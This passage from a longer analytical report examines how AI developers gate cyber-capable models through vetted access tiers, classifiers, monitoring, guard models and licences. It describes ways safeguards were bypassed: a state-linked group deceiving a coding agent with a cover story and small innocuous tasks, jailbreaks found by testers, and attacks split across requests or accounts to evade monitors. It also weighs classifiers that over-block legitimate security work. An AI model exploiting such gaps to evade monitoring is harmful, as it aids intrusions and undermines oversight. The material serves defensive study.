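In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would at first release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, within a few weeks. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

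Anthropic said that a general release would need very strong safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them. In the meantime it added partners, reaching roughly 200 by June, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. That is far fewer than the thousands of individuals OpenAI was aiming for in April, but most of those individuals could use only the ordinary model with less strict filters.

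Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program for vetted security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company merged the two schemes in October into a single programme with three tiers. Every tier includes the newer Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to make them block fewer harmless coding requests.

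The Korean journalist 정 (2026) describes who each tier is for in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*. Defence access is for public bodies, companies and universities that analyse vulnerabilities or run security operations centres. Red-team access adds penetration testing but still restricts tasks that could cause large-scale damage. Specialised access is for a few organisations that test the protections of power grids, aviation, telecoms, interbank payments and government networks. Glasswing's members moved into this tier automatically, while Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants. Customers accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

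The two companies' schemes now look similar from the outside but loosen different safeguards. Anthropic's programme centres on the classifiers around its models, which it can tighten for one customer without changing the model. OpenAI's Cyber models have fewer refusals built into their weights. Anyone who gets into an approved OpenAI account can therefore use a model that seldom refuses, so a failure of identity checks or monitoring matters more.

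### Can the provider identify the user?

Identity checks deter misuse only if the provider can identify users, see what they are doing, and take away something they value, and the checks are only as effective as the provider's weakest of these three abilities.

Ordinary registration is a poor way to identify who is using a hosted model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They bought access through proxy services, which resell it to customers the model's developer would turn away. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillation traffic with that of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic traced the campaigns through shared network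 addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. These campaigns aimed to copy the model, but a malware writer could buy access the same way. OpenAI's *Security* news page also lists a coordinated distillation campaign that the company disrupted in September 2026.

Verification makes fake accounts harder to create. To protect real accounts from theft, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware key since September. A thief who tricks someone into revealing their password still can't log in without the key. The key doesn't stop a user from lending out an account that is already logged in, or an intruder who already controls the user's computer from using the account.

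Sharing is harder to police in organisations, because OpenAI approves the company and the company decides which employees qualify. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outsiders. To help enforce this for GPT-6 Cyber, it refuses API requests from unapproved networks. That would stop someone from using a stolen key at home, but not a dishonest employee, or a reseller who relays requests through the approved company's own network.

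On third-party platforms, another business stands between OpenAI and the user, so OpenAI can see less about who is using a model and why. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models on these platforms. It has since relaxed this position at least in part, as Amazon's Bedrock service now offers the GPT-5.6 models for both Daybreak tiers.

Security firms that want to use the models for their clients have a separate partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner agrees the limits of a job with the client, runs the model and reviews the findings, but does not give the client access to it. This is probably safer than reselling access, because a penetration-testing firm has a contract, a reputation and some knowledge of whose network it is testing, and a model has none of these.

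The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply. Its notice doesn't give the number of accounts or indicate that their owners had misused them.

### Can the provider see the misuse?

Knowing a user's name does not show whether they have permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI asks approved users for a legal attestation that their work is authorised, and Daybreak's rules limit them to systems they own or are allowed to test. Because a user can lie in the attestation, OpenAI cannot tell from it whether the server's owner agreed, though it does give OpenAI grounds to act afterwards.

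*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations. The operators told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive tests, and they broke the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, spent the next ten days tracing its extent and banned accounts as it identified them. It also warned the victims it could identify and informed the authorities.

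The case supports logging, since Anthropic could hardly have mapped the campaign by judging each request separately. It is weaker evidence that misuse can be prevented, because the group had accounts even though Anthropic does not sell its service in China, and some victims lost data before the bans. Requiring a verified business identity would have made the cover story harder to maintain, although a state intelligence service can set up a company or recruit someone inside one.

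Closer monitoring also has drawbacks for honest users. In late October 2026 OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Security researchers objected that their work might train a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. Researchers often handle unpublished flaws in clients' systems, so a scheme will lose some of its intended users if they don't trust it with that information.

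### Does losing the account matter?

Banning accounts does little to stop misusers who treat them as disposable. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who registered ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for a single conversation, made one improvement to the malware, and then switched to a new account. OpenAI banned the accounts it found.

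Suspension achieved more in a case in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. A criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to help write the ransom demands. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to recognise similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities. The ban interrupted one operation, and the classifier could make it harder to run another from a new account. Neither could recover the stolen data or stop the criminal from moving to another service.

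Users have more to lose from a ban when their accounts are verified. OpenAI allows no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and a banned user can't replace a real identity as easily as an email address. A security firm could lose a tool its staff depend on and have to explain the loss to clients. These penalties should deter an employee tempted to misuse a work account much more than a state group, which can use a downloaded model instead.

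The evidence doesn't settle how much more misuse verified access prevents than ordinary registration. The three attacks that developers documented in 2025 all came before Trusted Access existed, so they show the weakness of ordinary registration but not how well the verified tiers perform. Developers' reports also cover only the misuse they caught, so they can't count criminals who were deterred by the requirements for Daybreak Red and never applied. My reading would change if developers published how many verified accounts they had suspended, and for what.

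### Defenders whom vetting leaves out

Vetting favours large companies, which can most easily prove that they are defenders. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access protects companies able to afford the contracts and compliance work, while the open-source projects they depend on have no budget for either. The volunteers who maintain those projects then receive large numbers of bug reports from other people's tools.

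Daybreak's rules partly support his point. An independent researcher can apply for Blue but normally not for Red. Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a lone maintainer, however good their record, gets more refusals from the newest model than a company's red team does.

Nationality can also be an obstacle. A non-US telecoms operator that wants Anthropic's highest tier must pass vetting that involves the US government, which it may be unwilling or unable to do. The 16 firms OpenAI names as Daybreak partners are all headquartered in North America or Europe. Several work worldwide, but a company in Nairobi or Jakarta that relies on them is buying protection from abroad instead of building its own expertise.

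OpenAI replies that it does not want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It says it prefers objective criteria that can be automated over time, such as identity verification, to case-by-case judgement, and it aims to serve legitimate defenders "large and small". Riley reports that in November OpenAI also extended early Astra access through Blue to more individual researchers. The principle is reasonable, but Red still depends on OpenAI's judgement of an organisation. The company's announcements give no acceptance rates by country or size, which would show how the criteria work in practice.

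Both developers also offer help without giving out a permissive model. By April, OpenAI had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic included maintainers of critical open-source software among its priorities for expanding Glasswing in the US and overseas. It has since launched OSS Scanner, which gives projects regular free scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026).

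A volunteer with a few hours a week may benefit more from a scan that comes with a proposed patch than from access to GPT-6 Cyber. Such a scan is less useful to someone investigating a live break-in, who needs to ask a model about the attacker's code that night and can't wait for an application to be approved.

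## Classifiers that screen requests and generated code

Defenders waiting for approval must use the standard service, where classifiers screen traffic more strictly than for verified users. A classifier estimates how likely text is to belong to a forbidden category, and the provider decides in advance what score is too high and what happens when text exceeds it.

### From a written policy to a score

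The developer starts with a written policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the process most clearly, though for biology rather than code. The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is a set of rules for telling forbidden content from allowed content. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They generated new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

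Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which was released that September, describes how the company trained the cyber classifiers. Staff collected forbidden cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They then added attacks written by automated red-teamers, programs that attack the company's own defences. They gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because Anthropic believes these make widespread abuse possible.

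OpenAI used the same categories of cyber request to train GPT-5.3-Codex's refusals and to define what its classifiers detect. This keeps the two safeguards consistent, but if the policy wrongly classifies a type of request as low-risk, both are likely to let it through.

The developer also has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold usually raises recall, the share of forbidden items that the classifier catches, and lowers precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic system, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of no more than half a percentage point on ordinary multi-turn conversations. OpenAI instead required its first-stage cyber classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content and accepted the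 resulting false alarms.

### Scoring a prompt and an unfinished answer

The simplest classifier checks the prompt before the model responds. It can stop a request early, but it has to decide without seeing the response. An output classifier checks the response as the model generates it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can cut it off partway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack on Anthropic's 2025 system, which used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. Both exploited that separation. One scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and the other disguised the answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated.

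Human testers found two serious weaknesses in the new system in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be chance. They found five in a later version in 569,000 queries. The total for the two newer versions is seven, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

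The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller first-stage classifier that screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the threshold there can be low. But the second stage never checks what the first one misses. If OpenAI's first stage catches 90% of harmful answers and its second catches 88.8% of those it receives, the pair catches about 80%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

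A linear probe is cheaper still, because it reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. These numbers, called activations, are the outputs of the model's internal units as it processes text. After token *t*, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations, W contains a learned weight for each one, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the total over a run of consecutive tokens before converting it, so that one odd word could not cause a whole exchange to be classified as harmful.

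The final system uses a probe for the first stage and combines it with a separate classifier for the second. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system, and used about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the successive designs, and none got the final one to answer all eight target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model.

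All of those tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and relatively few people have an ordinary reason to ask for operational details about them. Software developers ask about login systems and network scanning every day, so the same design will probably produce more false alarms on code.

Anthropic modelled its cyber screening on this work. In Fable 5.1, a probe checks all traffic for cyber content and passes anything it flags to a language-model classifier. The two scores together determine whether to block it. SC Media describes the same two stages in the original Fable 5.

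### What happens after a high score

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page in its developer documentation, states that customers with zero data retention may get an error instead of an answer to a suspicious request, or partway through one. Any customer that sends enough suspicious traffic can temporarily lose access, and the page's appeals section refers to a seven-day period. If a customer identifies its end users, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

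Another option is to send the request to a weaker model. OpenAI did this with some high-risk traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that the substitute is GPT-5.2, and that users see a message about the switch and can report a mistake. Similarly, when Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that Fable 5's classifiers detected as being about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, and the user was told.

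Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports such fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. Testers who asked harder technical questions saw higher rates. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A model with a low average fallback rate can therefore still be almost unusable for one profession.

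An honest user is usually better off with a weaker model's answer than with none, but an attacker also gets whatever that model will provide. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all tests of cyber capability, which left the model's performance on those tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over the older model, but this is reassuring only if Opus 4.8 is itself safe enough.

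*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first posted in June, found that comparable attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 and 5.76% on Opus 4.8. In a separate cybersecurity category, which included malware and exploit requests but not coding as a whole, the rates were 0.28% and 9.24%. The study did not model the real services' output filters, which should lower the rates.

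### What Fable 5's cyber classifiers block and allow

Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not stop. The table shows examples from each of the list's four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; evading antivirus software; sending stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
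| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; moving between machines inside a network; finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
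| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; responding to break-ins; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of networks, but it prohibits both uses because they help attackers much more. The cyber classifiers do not cover some other misconduct, such as ordinary fraud, cheating in games and automated web scraping, although separate classifiers may.

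Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities that several widely available models could already find. The classifiers were supposed to stop it only from finding vulnerabilities that those models could not, and from automatically generating exploits.

In September Anthropic simplified the rule. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often don't have the source. The file type is a rough indication of who is asking, since anyone, including an attacker, can read open-source code, and a company may have lost the source of an old program and kept only the compiled version. Anthropic also counts taking malware apart as benign, and this work usually starts from a compiled program, so the classifier has to judge what the user is looking for as well as the file type.

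Anthropic prefers to block borderline requests, and it calls the range of probably harmless requests it blocks the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but inconveniences more honest users. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

A way past the margin led to a dispute three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

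Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic said the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, where the work was routine and defensive. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. A provider can fix a hosted model this quickly, but Anthropic reported no change to the other models that could write the same code.

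### Ranking the failures

The companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic responded with a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
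- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

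Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected a common logging library. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Rating jailbreaks by capability gain is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but it doesn't measure the classifier well. If a new open-weight model can do what a jailbroken Fable 5 can, the jailbreak's severity rating falls even though the classifier hasn't improved. The Amazon finding would presumably rate near the bottom of the scale for the same reason. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

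### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare, so false positives make up an even larger share of a classifier's alarms than of refused security requests, because the classifier screens all traffic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones.

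- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 / 5,095 ≈ 2%

Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than catching every malicious session, which would add only five true alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, the share of all traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged, there would be about 500 false alarms and 16% of all alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be no more than about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

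OpenAI reports that the reasoning model that makes the second check on GPT-5.3-Codex traffic caught 77.8% of the forbidden user prompts in a difficult test set, and that 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. On GPT-5.3-Codex's answers, it caught 88.8% of the forbidden ones, and 24.1% of its flags were correct. Cybersecurity experts labelled the test set by hand, and it included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. These figures don't translate directly to ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are presumably much rarer but most harmless ones are easier to recognise. OpenAI says it deliberately favoured recall, and warns that false alarms create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the discovery of real attackers.

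Testers trying to defeat the classifier also found gaps. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the classifier should have blocked but did not. In about ten hours, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that produced violating answers to 77.8% of test requests, with up to 200 tries at each. In normal use, 200 tries might well draw attention to the account, which is one reason to keep counting flags after a block.

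The response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be real. In the illustrative example, sending 5,000 harmless sessions to a weaker model would annoy people, but banning 5,000 innocent users to remove 95 malicious ones would be indefensible. Reviewing all 5,095 alarms by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 21 working weeks.

### Why code is hard to screen

Classifiers share the main weakness of trained refusals, which is that text seldom shows whether the user has permission. OpenAI gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them, who may not own the code.

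An attacker can also naturally spread a coding job over several requests, since programmers routinely divide large tasks into small functions and tests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a monitor needs a memory of earlier requests to detect such attacks.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours on tasks that involved reproducing exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. It sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

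Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the four exploits are weak evidence of how much the stronger model helps an attacker, but the company didn't report testing the weaker models alone. OpenAI also lists splitting a campaign into low-risk requests among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, and calls it "under-studied".

An agent's actions can provide evidence of misuse that a chat would not. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), when an attack is split across several requests, the agent typically does some smaller harm, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the one that completes the attack. A monitor that reads tool calls may therefore have time to intervene, even if every request from the user looks ordinary.

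### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose that each request in a divided attack has probability p of raising a flag. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in k requests is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a classifier flags each request in an attack independently with probability p = 0.1, it would flag at least one request in about 57% of attacks that take k = 8 requests (1 − 0.9^8).

Harmless sessions accumulate flags too. If each harmless request has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session of eight requests has a 3.9% chance of at least one. Waiting for two flags before acting would catch only 19% of the attacks but cut false alarms to about 0.07% of harmless sessions. A sensible system might therefore withhold an answer after one flag and ask a person to review the session after several.

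In practice the flags are rarely independent. If an attacker's wording gets past the classifier once, it may do so all eight times, and the chance of detection stays close to 10%. A penetration tester whose normal work resembles an attack may also be flagged repeatedly. A monitor that reads the whole transcript can do better than one that counts flags, because it can detect when individually harmless pieces combine into an attack.

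*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested attacks that were divided into pieces and spread across accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught essentially every divided attack that stayed within one context, but only 20% of those distributed across accounts. The researchers built a monitor that combines evidence from many accounts. It caught distributed misuse 30% earlier in the attack than standard monitors did, with almost no extra delay for about 99% of traffic. Over two months of adversarial testing, it also helped against jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on several accounts.

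That kind of monitoring requires a provider that can compare activity across many users. A company that hosts its own model can compare activity only among its own users.

### Guard models for open-weight deployments

A company that runs an open-weight coding model can add its own classifier. Several developers have released small models for this purpose, usually called guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The company's software sends each prompt to the guard model before passing it to the coding model, and can also run the answer through the guard model before showing it to the user.

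Most guards are designed to detect harmful conversation in general, of which malware is a small part. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 to check code that models had written for ordinary developer prompts. The researchers considered it the only suitable open-source baseline, partly because its categories include malware and cybersecurity misuse.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports separate results for code, and they are poor. The table shows several guards' results on its insecure-code test when they saw only the user's request.

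| Guard | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLM Guard | 30.8% | 0.8% |

The smaller Llama Guard 3 had the highest catch rate, but it flagged safe and unsafe requests almost equally often, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. ShieldGemma flagged nothing. Showing LLM Guard the model's answer as well as the request did not help: it caught 29.7% and wrongly flagged 2.5%. Of the requests optimised to get past it, 84.6% succeeded. These results concern insecure code, and a guard might do better on an open request for malware such as ransomware, but a company can't assume that a general guard can assess code.

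Comparisons from 2026 include newer guards but do not score code separately. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts and Meta's PromptGuard 0.6%. In *Poly-Guard*, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged safe code requests at about fifty times its *GuardrailAgent* rate. The two tests used different prompts, so the ratio isn't exact, but a company that relied on the general figure could badly underestimate how often the guard would wrongly flag its programmers' requests.

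*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen guards and found that results varied by domain. It also flagged one of NVIDIA's newer Nemotron guards for possible leakage on one test, meaning the guard may have seen some of the test material in training. Guards can also slow coding agents. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version took about 153 milliseconds per check on the researchers' equipment, which would add about 46 seconds to an agent session with 300 checks. A company would do well to test a guard on its own developers' requests, including some from its security team, before relying on any published score.

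Fine-tuning the coding model does not alter a guard that runs as a separate program and reads only text. A company that hosts an open-weight model can access its activations and could also train a probe on them. Fine-tuning changes those activations, however, so the company would need to retest the probe after each update and perhaps retrain it.

Like any external filter, a guard classifier restricts only people who can't change the system around the model, such as ordinary employees using a bank's internal coding assistant. Someone who self-hosts the model to write malware can leave the guard out, because the model runs without it.

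## Licences and usage policies passed down from the base model

A self-hosting user can leave out the guard classifier, but the weights still come with a licence that sets the developer's terms for using, changing and sharing the model. Some licences allow almost anything, while others forbid harmful uses and require anyone who makes a derivative model to pass on the ban.

### Restrictive and permissive licences

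Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives away the weights but requires users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy", which forms part of the contract. Anyone who distributes the weights, a derivative, or a product containing either must "provide a copy of this Agreement" and display the words "Built with Llama". A company that makes a coding model from Llama 4 owns its changes, but it must give its customers Meta's rules along with them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same terms.

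Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids creating "malicious code, malware, computer viruses" or doing anything else that could impair a website or computer system. The clause has no exception for systems whose owner has agreed to a test, so read literally, it would prohibit the work of many penetration testers. A separate clause forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Retraining Llama 4 to stop refusing would therefore seem to breach the policy even if nobody used the retrained model to write malware. The corresponding list of prohibitions in Meta's policy for the older Llama 3 has no such rule.

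BigCode, the research collaboration that made the StarCoder coding models, releases them under a licence called OpenRAIL-M. Users agree not to "generate and/or disseminate malware" or other content meant to harm electronic systems. Obeying this rule is "a condition to the grants", so a user who breaks it loses permission to use the model. Someone who shares a derivative may choose a different licence, as long as it includes the same restrictions or similar ones that "accomplish the same purpose". Offering the model through an API counts as sharing it. The licence's definition of a modified model also looks broad enough to cover a new model trained on StarCoder's outputs.

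The licensing lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, criticised an earlier version of this licence. That version required distributors to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" but did not specify who would enforce them. BigCode's version drops the phrase but still does not require distributors to check what their users do.

Permissive licences don't restrict what people use a model for. The standard MIT licence lets people deal in the software "without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright and permission notices. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under MIT. Writing ransomware with GLM-5.2 is still a crime in most countries, but it doesn't breach the licence.

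Some Chinese developers have added conditions to the MIT text, mostly about credit and money. None of the conditions described here concerns malicious code. Moonshot AI requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". Its terms for the newer Kimi K3 are stricter. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that a business that sells access to models and takes more than 20 million dollars in a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence for the full GLM-5.3 is close to MIT apart from one clause that applies above 10 billion dollars.

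| Licence | Example | Rule on malicious code | What a derivative's distributor must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Llama 4 | Forbids it | The agreement, including the use policy, and a "Built with Llama" label |
| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | StarCoder | Forbids it | The same or similar restrictions, a copy of the licence, and notes on the changes |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | None | Copyright and permission notices; large products must also display the model's name |
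| MIT | GLM-5.2 | None | Copyright and permission notices |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | None | The licence, existing notices, and a statement of which files changed |

### Which rules reach a Cursor user

Cursor's Composer 2 is a good test of what a derivative model inherits, because its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, has a permissive licence and reaches users through several other companies. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* page lists the licence as modified MIT. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had named Cursor's maker among American companies adopting Chinese models.

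Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, Kimi K2.5, although Cursor's monthly revenue was almost certainly above 20 million dollars. If Cursor had simply downloaded the model, the main question would have been whether it had to display Moonshot's model name. After the connection became public, however, Moonshot described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks, in a statement quoted by deepakness in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. A private contract may therefore have replaced or waived the public licence's display condition. It may also contain rules on misuse, but its terms are not public.

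Composer's users send requests to Cursor's service and never receive the weights, so Cursor's terms of service bind them, not Moonshot's licence. If Cursor wants to forbid them from writing malware with Composer, it has to put that rule in its own terms.

Each company can enforce only its own agreement, and victims of misuse are not party to any of them. Moonshot could pursue Cursor for breaking the licence, Fireworks could stop serving Cursor, and Cursor can suspend a user. Moonshot could do very little about a Cursor user who wrote ransomware, since it has no contract with that person, no record of the requests and no clause against malware.

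Cursor's licence obligations would have been different with another base model. With Llama 4, Cursor would have had to label its product and pass on Meta's agreement. Meta's malware ban would apparently have applied to Cursor's customers too, because people who receive Llama inside a finished product are exempt only from the section on companies with over 700 million monthly users. With StarCoder, Cursor would have had to include BigCode's restrictions in its own terms. With either model, the companies running the service would still have been the only ones able to see a breach.

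### Model cards that repeat the base model's rules

Developers usually publish a model card, a page of documentation, alongside the weights. Makers of derivatives often address misuse in the card by relying on the base model's terms. The card for *minotaur-15B-GGML*, a model released under StarCoder's licence, has a box for downloaders to tick to promise that they will follow BigCode's use restrictions. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a Portuguese-language derivative of Llama 2, reproduces Meta's malicious-code clause with "Llama" changed to "Bode".

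Such a card shows that the maker knew about the restrictions and passed them on. That has some value, because a company's lawyers can see what they are agreeing to and a host can point to the text if it drops a customer. The card provides no evidence about how the derivative responds to a request for malware.

The original developer's usage policy may be a better guide to a model's behaviour than a copy attached to a fine-tuned version, since the developer can train the model to match the policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the risks Meta tried to reduce in Llama 2's safety training "correspond closely" to the use policy in its licence. Anthropic likewise used its own policy to decide which of Claude 3's refusals were mistakes. Fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour even when the policy is copied word for word. The minotaur model card,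 for instance, lists a training set labelled "unfiltered", but the licence terms don't show how that data affected the model's refusals.

BigCode requires people who share a derivative to document their changes at least as well as the original model is documented. A list of datasets could satisfy this, because the clause doesn't mention safety tests. A more useful model card would give refusal rates for the base model and the derivative on the same malicious-code prompts, along with the share of legitimate security requests that each declines. MoCHA reports the refusal-rate comparison for nine fine-tuned models, so it is feasible for at least a small research team.

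Referring users to the base model's terms is even less useful when its licence is permissive. If the model card for a GLM-5.2 derivative told users to follow the original licence, they would find no rule on malware in it.

### Hugging Face as an enforcer

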